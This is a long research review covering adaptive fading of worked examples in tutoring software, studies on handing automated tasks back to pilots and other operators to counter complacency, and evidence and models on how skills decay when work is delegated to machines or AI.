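The case for adaptive fading is that pupils learn at different speeds, so any fixed schedule will be too fast for some and too slow for others. Reisslein and colleagues tested their rule of adding or restoring steps on 65 high-school pupils who were new to circuits, comparing it with a fixed schedule that blanked out one more step after every two problems. Straight after practice, the adaptive group scored 95% on similar problems and the fixed group 87%, an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.36, where 0.40 counts as large. On unfamiliar problems, the adaptive group scored 20% and the fixed group 7% (f = 0.38), so adaptive fading helped, but most pupils still couldn't solve them.

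On similar problems, adaptive fading helped only pupils with lower school grades, who scored 95% with it and 77% with the fixed schedule (f = 0.68). Pupils with higher grades scored about 95% either way, which left little room for improvement. The adaptive group also spent nearly two minutes less on practice. But pupils in that group saw their first blank in the second problem, rather than the third as in the fixed group, so some of the benefit may have come from starting sooner.

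Renkl and colleagues tested adaptive fading in the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, once in a laboratory and once in a school. The laboratory study split 57 German pupils into three groups of 19: one solved every step, one had fixed fading, and one had fading that depended on how well they explained the steps. All three groups had to give reasons. Otieno and colleagues report that the adaptive group did better than the other two groups combined, by 0.49 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.59 a week later.

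That comparison pools fixed fading with no fading at all, so it can't show how much of the gain came from adapting. The classroom study, with 51 American pupils, has the same limitation. Its reported benefit was on a delayed test, where the adaptive group scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than the group that solved every step. The effect is large but comes from only 22 pupils.

In *Examples and Tutored Problems*, Shareghi Najar, Mitrovic and McLaren measured progress differently, by how much help the student had needed on the previous problem. The software used this to choose between a worked example, an example with one or two blanks, and a whole problem. Students learned significantly more this way than from a fixed sequence that alternated examples and problems. But the fixed sequence had no partly blank examples, so these may have helped as much as the adapting did.

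The most recent trial ran for a school year in real courses. In *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive*, Reddig, Gupta and colleagues studied 110 students who chose to use an algebra tutor at a technical college in Georgia. The tutor broke each problem into steps, sometimes as many as 20, each with a box for the student to fill in. One group always got every box. A second group got fewer boxes as their estimated mastery rose. The third saw only a box for the final answer but could add steps.

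| | All steps shown | Adaptive | Steps on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average course grade | 65% | about 76% | 79% |
| Adjusted difference in grade from the first group | – | +7.6 points (p = 0.062) | +9.8 points (p = 0.018) |
| Adjusted difference in problems completed | – | +68 (p = 0.323) | +239 (p = 0.001) |

The adaptive group's advantage in grades was not statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the advantage for steps on request. The trial gives no good reason to prefer one of these designs over the other, but both look better than always showing every step.

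Motivation may explain much of this. Students who saw all the steps finished only about 35% of the problems they started, and many gave up on the tutor. Reddig and colleagues estimate that completing more problems accounts for 28% of the on-request group's higher grades, though the uncertainty ranges from none of the gain to all of it. Error rates inside the tutor also fell faster in the two groups with fewer boxes, but a problem with one box offers fewer chances for mistakes than one with 20.

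### How fading goes wrong

If help fades too early, errors may jump on newly blank steps, especially among pupils who started out knowing less, but practice errors don't always reveal the problem. Among the 185 engineering students, those who knew less got 10.9 of their 12 practice steps right with fading, about the same as with example-problem pairs. On unfamiliar problems, they then averaged 3.7 out of 12 after fading and 5.6 after pairs. The differences between methods on that test were not statistically significant, but a designer who saw only the practice scores would have had no reason to look for any. Occasionally giving pupils whole problems without help is a better check.

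Software can also fade steps at the wrong time because its mastery estimate is wrong. Suppose a step offers two possible answers, so a pupil who lacks the skill guesses correctly half the time. Software that assumes a guess probability of 0.20 will put the estimate at 0.95 after two correct answers and blank out the step. With the right guess probability, the estimate would be only 0.78, and the pupil would need five correct answers in a row to pass the threshold.

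A designer can check whether the estimates are too high by comparing predicted errors with real ones. Among pupils with an estimate of 0.95, the example's probabilities imply that about 13% will get the next attempt wrong. If 25% do, the estimates are too high.

Reddig and colleagues think that inaccurate estimates may have hurt their adaptive group's results. They had no data to fit the probabilities beforehand, so they gave every skill the same starting values. They also averaged the estimates across each problem and always removed the later steps first. A student might have estimates of 0.95 for the first three steps of the equation and 0.15 for the division. The average would be 0.75, so the software would keep the box for multiplying out the bracket, which the student can already do, and remove later prompts, including the one the student needs for the division. Using each step's estimate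 separately would avoid this.

When pupils get the right answers without understanding them, the failure is the hardest kind to notice. Some of the 57 pupils in the laboratory study could produce the right number but couldn't name the principle behind it. Otieno and colleagues went back to these 57 pupils and compared wrong answers with wrong reasons during practice. Wrong reasons were much more strongly associated with lower test scores. On similar problems straight afterwards, the correlation was −0.65 for wrong reasons and −0.34 for wrong answers. On unfamiliar problems a week later, it was −0.49 for wrong reasons and −0.12 for wrong answers.

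A program that fades help based on correct answers alone would take it away from those pupils. Otieno and colleagues suggest waiting until the pupil can also explain the step. The comparison may slightly understate how useful answers are for judging pupils, because two of the three groups had many answers filled in for them and so made fewer attempts. The experiment also did not compare fading based on reasons with fading based on answers. The researchers recommend a trial with one group for each method and a third for the two combined.

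The pupils' reasons can also mislead, because pupils could pick them from a glossary and a correct one might be a guess. Renkl and colleagues expected explanations in pupils' own words to work better than menus, but none of the eight studies on their project page tested this.

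## Returning tasks to operators in automated systems

A designer of fading software mainly has to choose which step the pupil does next. Returning work to an operator takes more planning, because the designer must decide which task to return, what triggers the return, how long the operator keeps the task, how to notify the operator, and how the automation takes over again.

Suppose an autopilot hands over the steering 10 minutes into a flight. A spoken message tells the pilot to take the controls, and two minutes later the autopilot takes them back. If the pilot misses the message, nobody is flying the aircraft. If the autopilot resumes without announcing it, the pilot may go on moving a stick that no longer does anything.

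An automated system can return all or part of a task to the operator, though most experiments have returned a whole task. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report, adds a third option, in which the pilot keeps the task but the system changes what the task demands, for instance by accepting spoken commands instead of hand movements. Morrison and two colleagues also suggest automating the harder or less rewarding tasks, because pilots are inclined to do the easier ones themselves. That makes sense for controlling workload, but it gives pilots the least practice at the hardest tasks, so a system designed to return work may need to return those tasks.

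### Choosing a trigger

Researchers have mostly studied triggers as a way to help overloaded operators. Keeping operators attentive instead requires a trigger that detects when they have attention to spare.

The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, which needs no sensors and which the operator can learn to expect. A designer can also base the schedule on a model of the operator, measuring beforehand when people's performance usually slips and timing the change for then. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, notes that predictable changes make it easier to keep track of who is doing what. But a schedule doesn't respond to current conditions, so it could return the engine gauges to the operator during a thunderstorm.

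A critical event, such as a new target on the radar, can trigger the change of control. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, give the example of software that intervenes when a hostile missile comes within a certain distance before the crew has engaged it. A system might return a task to a pilot when the aircraft reaches cruising altitude, since the pilot usually has little to do then. Events like these are easy to define, but Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) point out in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* that an event may not change the pilot's workload in the way the designer assumed. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) also argue, in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, that no one can list every event that matters.

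Measuring the operator's performance gets closer to what the designer wants to know, but it reveals a lapse only after it has happened, and an operator who mostly watches may do too little to measure. Laboratory researchers often address this by adding an artificial second task and measuring how well people keep it up, which De Greef and Arciszewski consider unfeasible in real work.

Poor performance can also have opposite causes. An operator may miss a fault because the automation usually catches faults, in which case handing the task back might help. Or the operator may miss it because three other things have gone wrong, in which case they should not be given another task. Montgomery's software automated a task in response to a poor score, while Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy treated poor monitoring as a reason to return one. Each rule suited its own experiment, but operators in a real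 control room would face both situations.

Brain waves, heart rate and pupil size can indicate people's workload even when they are doing nothing visible, but these signals have limits. De Greef and Arciszewski note that the body reacts to workload with a delay, and that a person can show signs of high workload while performing well through extra effort. The signals can also become uninformative when workload is high, which is when they are needed. In a study of air traffic control, Hilburn found that pupils were about the same size under heavy traffic with or without automation, perhaps because they were already fully dilated.

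Progress on returning tasks to operators has been slow. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive automation on US Army pilots. They judged that turning noisy body signals into reliable triggers for the automation was currently technically infeasible, so they used a computer model that gave a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks.

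Combining several measures should reduce mistakes, and both Scallen's team and de Greef and Arciszewski favor it. But any trigger with a threshold can set off a loop in which a task keeps passing between the operator and the system. For example, a system might take over steering when a workload score rises above 70 and return it when the score falls below 70. Automation lowers the score to 60, so the system returns the steering. Resuming it takes effort, which raises the score to 75, and the system takes over again. A designer can break this loop by returning the task only when the score has stayed below, say, 50 for a minute.

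Montgomery tested a related fix in which the software switched modes only after performance had crossed a threshold and continued to change beyond it. This gave better results than switching as soon as performance crossed the threshold, without leaving the task automated most of the time. People also made fewer mistakes about which mode they were in, but they did slightly worse on the secondary task.

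### Ten minutes with the engine gauges

The most often cited experiment on returning tasks to operators is Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions. They did the tracking (a steering task) and managed the fuel manually, while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation occasionally failed, and participants had to detect the failures.

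Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe this sort of monitoring in a companion to the 1991 report. In the task, four pointers fluctuate around the middle of their gauges. When one drifts too far, a red light normally comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. If the automation fails, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to spot the pointer and press the right key.

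The 1996 researchers compared three arrangements:

- In the model-based group, everyone got the gauges back for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session.
- In the performance-based group, people got the gauges back at the same point only if their monitoring so far had fallen short of a set standard.
- In the control groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

Every group detected few of the failures during the first 40 minutes with automation. Both adaptive groups then ran the gauges themselves for 10 minutes, and afterward they detected significantly more failures in the remaining automated blocks, which totaled 40 minutes.

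Ten minutes of work produced an impressive benefit. A fixed schedule worked as well as checking each person's performance, which suggests that the trigger can be simple. The main advantage of checking is that the system can leave people alone if they are already monitoring well.

But the experiment measured how well people monitored the automation and did not test whether they retained manual skill. All the testing took place within an hour and a half of flying, so the results do not establish whether alternating between manual and automatic control preserves skill over weeks.

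The hand-back may also have worked because it gave participants ten minutes of practice at almost exactly what the researchers then measured. To run the gauges by hand, participants looked for a stray pointer and pressed a key, which is also how they caught failures of the automation. Most jobs don't have this overlap. Ten minutes of steering gives a pilot no practice at checking engine gauges, and the experiment is not evidence that it would improve the pilot's monitoring of them.

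### Why a short return might restore attention

Farrell and Lewandowsky proposed an explanation in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). Their model is a network of simple units whose connections get stronger or weaker with experience, and it could become complacent through ordinary learning. Each time the automation fixes a fault, the network does nothing, which strengthens the link between faults and doing nothing. When the gauges return to manual control, every fault requires a key press again, and the link between fault and response recovers.

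The model reproduced the basic complacency effect and the benefit of returning control from time to time. It also reproduced the effects of a more complex task and of varying the automation's reliability.

The reliability effect comes from an experiment in the 1992 report. Twenty-four adults monitored automated gauges with 16 faults in every 10-minute block. For half of them, the computer's reliability was constant, at either 14 or 9 faults caught per block. For the others, it alternated between the two. By the fifth block, the alternating group was catching more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while the constant group was still catching few. Whether the constant number was 14 or 9 made no significant difference. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

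In that experiment, people stopped checking because the machine was consistent, even when it was consistently bad. Returning the task to them interrupts that consistency. This account is plausible, but Farrell and Lewandowsky were explaining results they already knew, and other explanations would fit too. For example, getting the gauges back may remind people that the gauges matter.

If the learning account is right, the benefit should wear off as the automation goes back to fixing faults, because the operator learns again to do nothing each time it fixes one. On this account, a very short hand-back might also undo too little of the learning for the benefit to last.

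### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have not reliably reproduced the 1996 improvement. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested shorter and more frequent hand-backs. The 54 students flew four 25-minute sessions, and half of them got the gauges back for five minutes after roughly 20 minutes of automation. Those students detected more faults and responded faster while they had the gauges, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

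Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013), in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, came closer to the original. They returned the monitoring task once, halfway through the experiment, and compared old and new versions of the simulation on old and new screens. Returning the task had no significant effect.

Small samples could explain either failure. Jones had only nine people for each combination of hand-back and reliability, and Stader and colleagues divided 60 people among several groups. Five minutes may also be too short. But unfamiliarity with the method is not a good explanation, because Mustapha Mouloua, one of the three researchers behind the 1996 experiment, supervised Jones's dissertation and co-wrote the 2013 paper.

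In *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, Lyu, Li and Lee (2023) tested whether hand-backs help people deal with an emergency. They had 26 people fly a Cessna simulator twice between Hong Kong and Guangzhou. On one flight, the autopilot flew until the engine shut down after 42 minutes. The other flight was the same, except that participants had to fly by hand for two minutes at the 10- and 30-minute marks. Half the group did the flight with hand-backs first.

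After the engine failure, participants kept the aircraft steadier on the flight in which tasks were handed back to them. The aircraft's roll averaged 6.4 degrees from level, compared with 9.2 on the other flight, and the measures of fluctuation in pitch and roll were about half as large. Average pitch did not differ significantly between the flights.

They also looked at their instruments more often while the autopilot was flying. Among the 21 people with usable eye-tracking data, average glances at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, rose from 61 to 139 during the cruise, and glances at the altimeter rose from 34 to 73. These counts exclude periods of manual flying.

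This is encouraging, but the evidence on flying is weaker than the evidence on glances. Three of the four comparisons of flight control were significant, with p-values from 0.027 to 0.041, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for four comparisons. Lyu and colleagues call the participants student pilots, but describe them as university students who practiced in the simulator until they could handle it. Four extra minutes at the controls may have helped people this new to flying simply by giving them practice. Researchers could test this by giving everyone four minutes of manual flying, before takeoff in one condition and during the cruise in the other.

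| Experiment | People | Hand-back | After the automation resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1996 | Not comparable | Gauges, 10 min, once | More automation failures detected |
| Jones, 2007 | 54 | Gauges, 5 min, repeated | No lasting improvement |
| Stader and colleagues, 2013 | 60 | Gauges, once | No significant effect |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2023 | 26 | Flying, 2 min, twice | More glances at instruments, steadier flying after engine failure |

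### Switching every few minutes or seconds

Other researchers asked whether frequent switching does harm. Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues had 24 non-pilots do three flight tasks by hand for 10 minutes, then with one task automated for 10 minutes, then by hand again. They repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task generally helped people with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. The researchers found no sign that people did worse when they resumed doing the automated task by hand.

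Only six people had any given task automated, so a moderate drop in performance could have gone undetected. The researchers also averaged performance over 10-minute blocks, so a pilot who struggled for the first 15 seconds could still have a good average.

Scallen, Hancock and Duley tested much shorter cycles. Six experienced pilots did a tracking task that switched between automatic and manual control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while they managed fuel and monitored gauges by hand. Over each full manual period, tracking was significantly worse with 60-second cycles than with 15-second ones. But in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, cycle length made no difference.

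The extra errors in the longer cycles must have come later in the manual period. The pilots may have concentrated on tracking when they first got it back, then turned back to the fuel and gauges. Scallen and colleagues still concluded that excessively short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. Their tracking results alone do not support that conclusion. Because the study had only six pilots, the results are also weak evidence that 15-second cycles are safe.

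Bailey and colleagues used the operator's brain waves to decide when to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. Their software calculated an engagement index by dividing the power of beta waves, which tend to accompany alertness, by the combined power of alpha and theta waves, which tend to accompany relaxation or drowsiness, and multiplying by 20. It updated the index every two seconds using the previous 20 seconds of recording. To keep engagement steady, the system returned the task to the operator when the index fell below that person's usual level and automated it again when the index rose above that level. The automated periods lasted about 10 seconds on average.

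The comparison group followed copied, or *yoked*, schedules, so both groups did the same amount of manual tracking at the same intervals. Any difference between them had to come from matching the switches to the person's own state.

People whose own brain waves controlled the task detected 87% of the automation's failures on the gauges, compared with 77% in the yoked group. With 18 people in each group, the difference was not significant. Both groups had the task handed back to them, so the experiment doesn't show whether hand-backs are better than constant automation.

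Earlier brain-wave experiments had reported better tracking, but they used easier comparisons. As Bailey and colleagues explain, Freeman and colleagues compared the sensible rule with its reverse, which drives engagement towards extremes. Prinzel and colleagues found tracking about 15% better than with no automation. Neither comparison shows that using brain waves is better than using a clock. Kaber and Riley (1999) regulated workload using performance on a second task and reported improvements in both the main task and the monitoring, so a headset may not be necessary.

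### What can go wrong at the switch

Handing a task back adds work, so an operator who is already busy may have to neglect something else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Returning one task could therefore make operators worse at monitoring the tasks that remain automated. This could not happen in the 1996 experiment, because monitoring the gauges was the only automated task.

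People can also lose track of whether a task is theirs or the computer's. In Montgomery's first experiment, 17 students kept the water in two reservoirs within safe levels while responding to a set of gauges and a colored bar. The gauge task could switch to automatic. When the computer controlled the switching, students more often pressed a gauge key while the task was already automated, especially if the computer controlled switches both to and from automatic. These unnecessary key presses did no harm in the experiment, but the same confusion could lead a pilot to leave a task undone, thinking the autopilot was doing it.

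In Montgomery's second experiment, the computer signaled when to switch tasks, and the operator made the switch. Previously the computer had switched the task and informed the operator. Having operators make the switch reduced the share of these errors, which suggests that doing so is a better reminder than reading that the switch has happened.

The seconds just after control switches are probably the most dangerous. Vogl and colleagues cite earlier studies in which sudden transfers slowed people's responses or disrupted communication. Operators can therefore practice takeovers most safely when the system is stable and a slow start would not matter. But practicing then may not prepare them for an emergency takeover.

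### Who should decide

So far the system has mostly decided when to return a task. With adaptable automation, the operator decides, which should avoid unwelcome interruptions. The objection is that deciding also takes attention, and De Greef and Arciszewski expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra job of switching.

Bailey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, again with 40 students. Participants could press a key to automate the tracking task for 10 seconds whenever they felt they needed help. They managed the fuel less accurately than yoked partners who got the same automation without having to ask, and they rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 against 61. The brain-wave group in the first experiment had rated it 59.

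These results make adaptable automation look worse than it probably is. The automation switched off after 10 seconds, so people had to keep deciding whether to ask for it again. The researchers acknowledge that letting people choose how long it lasted might have worked better. People who used the automation more often also tracked less accurately, and the researchers thought the switching had distracted them. But participants had been told to ask for help when their performance was slipping, so poor tracking may have caused the requests. The comparison with the brain-wave system is between two separate experiments, and the only significant difference was in workload.

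A larger problem with handing tasks back is that people tend to leave things as they are. In Bailey's adaptable condition, tracking went back to manual unless the person acted, and most people used the automation only about 7% of the time. In the pilot study that preceded Montgomery's experiments, the computer automated the gauges and left operators to take them back, but people seemed to leave them automated. Operators who are left to volunteer for manual work will probably do very little of it, as the habits of Casner's Boeing pilots suggest.

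A compromise is for the system to suggest a change and the operator to make it. Vogl and colleagues tested this with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The software chose a task to automate when a workload model estimated that the pilot was overloaded, and a task to return when it estimated that the pilot was underloaded. In the forced condition, the software made these changes itself, and the pilot could not overrule them. In the voluntary condition, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. Each pilot flew each condition for 10 minutes with a plain display and 10 minutes with an extra panel explaining the workload estimate.

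The researchers froze the simulation at intervals and asked about the situation. These are the average scores, along with the pilots' ratings of their workload:

| | Plain, forced | Plain, voluntary | Extra panel, forced | Extra panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 70% | 85% | 57% | 82% |
| Knowing the current readings | 62% | 51% | 66% | 60% |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

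Voluntary switching greatly improved the pilots' understanding and hardly changed their workload ratings. This is a better result for operator control than Bailey's, perhaps because the pilots only had to respond to a suggestion rather than judge for themselves when to switch.

The improvement may be narrower than it looks. One question about understanding was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and a pilot who had approved each change should find that easy. Scores for knowing the current readings were lower with voluntary switching. The experiment is therefore good evidence that consent helps people remember who is in control, but weaker evidence that it improves their awareness of other things.

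Vogl and colleagues also report better-calibrated trust with voluntary switching, partly because pilots spent less time looking at tasks the automation was doing. But looking less could also be a sign of complacency. It is an improvement only if pilots still notice when the automation makes a mistake, which the trust measures did not assess.

The averages don't clearly support the researchers' claim that the extra panel increased workload, which is their reason for recommending that it be hidden by default. The pilots' own ratings were nearly identical with and without the panel, and they did slightly better on the warning-light task when it was visible. The evidence for voluntary switching is stronger than the evidence against explaining the switches.

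Every condition in this experiment included adaptive automation, so the experiment cannot confirm or refute the 1996 result. It shows that how a system returns a task matters, but not whether returning it leaves the pilot more attentive than constant automation would. The later experiment by Lyu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that brief hand-backs keep people engaged. The later experiments by Jones and by Stader and colleagues are evidence against relying on a lasting improvement in monitoring.

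Another compromise lets the system switch by default but allows the operator to overrule it. *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* compared this arrangement with fixed, adaptive and adaptable automation in a simulated robotic-arm task, and found that it improved performance. An override would let a busy operator refuse a hand-back, but it would also let a complacent operator refuse every one. A designer could instead let operators postpone a hand-back for a few minutes but not cancel it.

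## Setting how often work comes back

How often a system should return a task depends on why it returns the task. An operator needs the work back within a shift to stay attentive, as in the ten-minute experiment with the engine gauges, but may need it only every few weeks or months to maintain a skill. Few researchers have tested schedules for maintaining skills. Most of the evidence comes from people who stopped practising, rather than people whose work a machine had taken over.

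### Five sessions of flight planning

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) reports the closest direct test, which she ran at Iowa State University with her supervisor, Michael Dorneich. They taught 59 undergraduates to work out headings, flight times and fuel with an E6-B, a slide rule for pilots. Once the students could pass a practice test without errors, they began five sessions of flight planning, held two weeks apart, which 46 of them finished.

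The manual group used the slide rule every time. The alternating group switched between the slide rule and a tablet that did the calculations. The automated group used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the tablet in between. These are the average shares of correct answers, with tablet sessions marked "T":

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
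| Manual | 73% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| Alternating | 75% | 90% (T) | 45% | 95% (T) | 47% |
| Automated | 78% | 95% (T) | 97% (T) | 97% (T) | 37% |

(The thesis's text puts the automated group at 95% in the first session, but its table gives that score for the second session, when the group had the tablet.)

The automated group's accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points and the manual group's by about 20, a significant difference (p = 0.045). No other two groups differed significantly in how far they fell, and the final scores did not differ significantly. Volz, Yang and colleagues (2016) wrote in an earlier report on the same experiment, *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, that the alternating group lost less skill than the automated group. The averages suggest this, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

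Alternation had a clearer effect on effort. In the last session, the automated group rated its workload at 5.7 on average, significantly higher than the alternating group's 3.9 and the manual group's 2.6. The automated group also took 10 minutes to finish, compared with 6.8 for the manual group.

Most surprisingly, the manual group practised every two weeks and still lost about a third of their accuracy, nearly all of it before the second session. They regained none of it over the next three sessions. Volz deliberately gave no feedback after each session, so a student who had forgotten how to set the slide rule could repeat the same mistake for nine weeks. Under those conditions, practising every two weeks (50%) was barely better than every four (47%).

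### How feedback changes the result

Practice with feedback has worked much better. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, randomly assigned 475 nursing students to practise CPR daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, four times in all. At each session, the students took a test, practised on a manikin that showed them their mistakes as they made them, and took the test again. For the 396 who finished, these are the average scores on arrival, before any practice that day:

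| Interval | Chest compressions, session 1 | Chest compressions, session 4 | Ventilations, session 1 | Ventilations, session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 62% | 90% | 18% | 88% |
| Weekly | 55% | 88% | 16% | 85% |
| Monthly | 55% | 83% | 18% | 78% |
| Quarterly | 60% | 81% | 23% | 68% |

Students who practised at shorter intervals improved more, but the comparison favors them because, at the fourth session, the daily group had last practised the day before and the quarterly group three months before. The trial doesn't show how well the daily group would have done after three months off.

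The quarterly group's results are the most useful for planning refreshers. Its scores rose from one session to the next despite the long gaps. By the fourth session, the students were above the 75% pass mark for compressions but still below it for ventilations, so an interval that works for one part of a job can be too long for another.

Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, also used a manikin that gave feedback and found no difference between three-month and six-month intervals. They suggest that six months may be enough. But the average score for compression depth was 83% with the shorter interval and 75% with the longer one, so a hospital that cares about depth might not want to rely on six months.

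### How quickly skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* is a 2025 meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component. It found that people who stop practising lose half of their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, so a supervisor who only times the work could easily miss the decline.

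These averages cover very different tasks. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes Sitterley and Berge's 1972 study of simulated space flight. Performance on procedures dropped sharply after one month without practice, while continuous control, such as steering, held up fairly well for three months. The Boeing pilots in Casner's study showed a similar pattern, flying well by hand but struggling with navigation.

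The loss may also come early and then level off. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices to keep a simulated aircraft at the right angle, then divided them into three matched groups. One group came back after six months, another after three and six, and the third after two, four and six. Every group had got significantly worse by its first return visit, and the groups that had waited two, three and six months did not differ significantly. The researchers had expected people to keep the skill at first and then lose it at an increasing rate.

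Each early visit also served as a refresher, with five 90-second runs. At two months, these runs brought people back to their level at the end of training. At three months they did not, which gives some support to short, frequent refreshers. But at six months the groups did not differ significantly, and people who had no refreshers did about as well as those who had two. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show which interval is best.

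The strongest predictor of how well people perform after a break is how well they had learned the skill beforehand. Gawron quotes several older reviews that reach this conclusion. One of them, by Prophet in 1976, adds that how much people forget depends mostly on the length of the break. If so, extra training at the start doesn't slow the decline much, but people begin at a higher level and take longer to reach an unsafe one.

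Extra training can also replace some refreshers. In a 1963 experiment that Gawron describes, rehearsal during the break helped people who had trained for a few days but made no difference to people who had trained for ten. Volz's students had learned the slide rule in a single visit, which may be another reason they did so badly.

Relearning a skill typically takes fewer than half as many trials as the original training. Gawron cites a 1971 study in which commercial pilots who had lost proficiency regained it with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. An organization that can wait a day for its people to retrain may not need to return work to them on a regular schedule.

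### How much work to keep

Besides an interval, a designer can set a quota, a minimum share of ordinary work that people do without the machine. The rest is the *delegation share*, the fraction of comparable tasks that a person leaves to the machine. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how this share affects skill.

In their model, skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the delegation share. Practice builds skill, and delegation wears it away. D sets how strongly delegation erodes skill compared with how strongly practice builds it:

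```
Change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]
```

Inside the square brackets, the first term is learning, which is greatest when the person does most of the tasks and still has a lot to learn. The second is loss through disuse. If the delegation share stays fixed, skill settles where the two terms are equal:

```
Settled skill = (1 − p) / (1 − p + D·p)
```

With D = 2 and half the tasks delegated, for example, skill settles at 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. The result depends heavily on D:

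| Delegation share | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Requiring people to do 20% of their tasks alone would preserve most of their skill if D were 0.1 but almost none if D were 2. Huang and Vishnoi use 2 as an illustrative default and have not fitted the model to any real job, so an employer can't use these numbers to choose a quota.

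Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulate quotas in a similar model. Making people do 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of tasks without AI leaves their capability at 0.22, 0.31, 0.42 or 0.53, where 1 is full capability. The researchers emphasize that a 20% quota preserves 92% more capability than their baseline, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. They fit their model to data, but based the rate of forgetting in each field on a single result. One of these results was the drop in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors, which may not have been a loss of skill.

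### When people choose how much to delegate

People rarely keep their delegation share fixed. If the AI does a task better than they do, they tend to use it more, which gives them less practice and makes the AI look better still. Huang and Vishnoi add this feedback loop with a second equation, in which a is the AI's skill and k is how quickly people change their habits:

```
Change in delegation share = k·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]
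```

The squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI do the task. Delegation rises when the person does worse and falls when the AI does worse.

The model now has two stable outcomes, in which the person either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing or delegates everything and loses the skill. Which one they reach depends on their initial skill and how much they delegate at the start. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is a delegation share of (1 − a) / (1 − a + D·a), which is one third when a is 0.5 and D is 2.

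Suppose two workers have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI, but one delegates 30% of tasks and the other 40%. The worker who delegates 30% gets enough practice to improve, overtakes the AI and relies on it less. The other falls below the AI, relies on it more and keeps getting worse.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that as the AI becomes more skilled, the share of work a person can delegate without triggering the decline in skill either falls or stays the same. A more capable AI can also delay the point at which assisted work becomes worse than what the person would have achieved by practising alone. A manager who judges a quota by the quality of assisted work could therefore conclude that the quota is working while people are losing their skill.

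The equations also show the effect of a fixed quota, meaning a minimum share of tasks that people must do alone. With the same values, a quota above two thirds would rule out the decline, because even a weak worker would get enough practice to overtake the AI eventually. With a smaller quota, skill could still decline, but not to zero. Under a 20% quota, someone on the declining path would delegate the other 80% of their tasks and end up with a skill of 0.11.

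If the AI's skill then rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the quota needed to rule out the decline would rise from two thirds to eight ninths. Few employers would accept a quota that high, because they would hardly be using the AI. If the AI were better than anyone could become, no quota would make people choose to rely on it less, though the quota would still determine how much skill they kept.

Huang and Vishnoi consider three other interventions, which change how people decide to delegate:

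- People cut back on AI more sharply when it does worse than they do. In the model, this helps only when they are better than the AI, so it does nothing for a novice who is still behind it.
- People treat each use of AI as having an extra cost, because it uses up a chance to practise. This has the same effect on their choices as making the AI less capable. With a cost of 0.21, for example, people would respond to an AI with a skill of 0.8 as if its skill were 0.5.
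- A teacher penalizes AI-generated work when they detect it. This makes sense in a course that forbids AI, but not in a job where people are supposed to use it.

It is plausible that good results can encourage people to give up the practice they need. The two extreme outcomes are less plausible, because people often keep using a tool for some tasks after they have become better than it. Huang and Vishnoi say they intend the model to show general patterns rather than predict anyone's behavior. The model also ignores spacing. It treats ten minutes of practice a day the same as a long session every few months, so it can help a designer think about a quota but not an interval.

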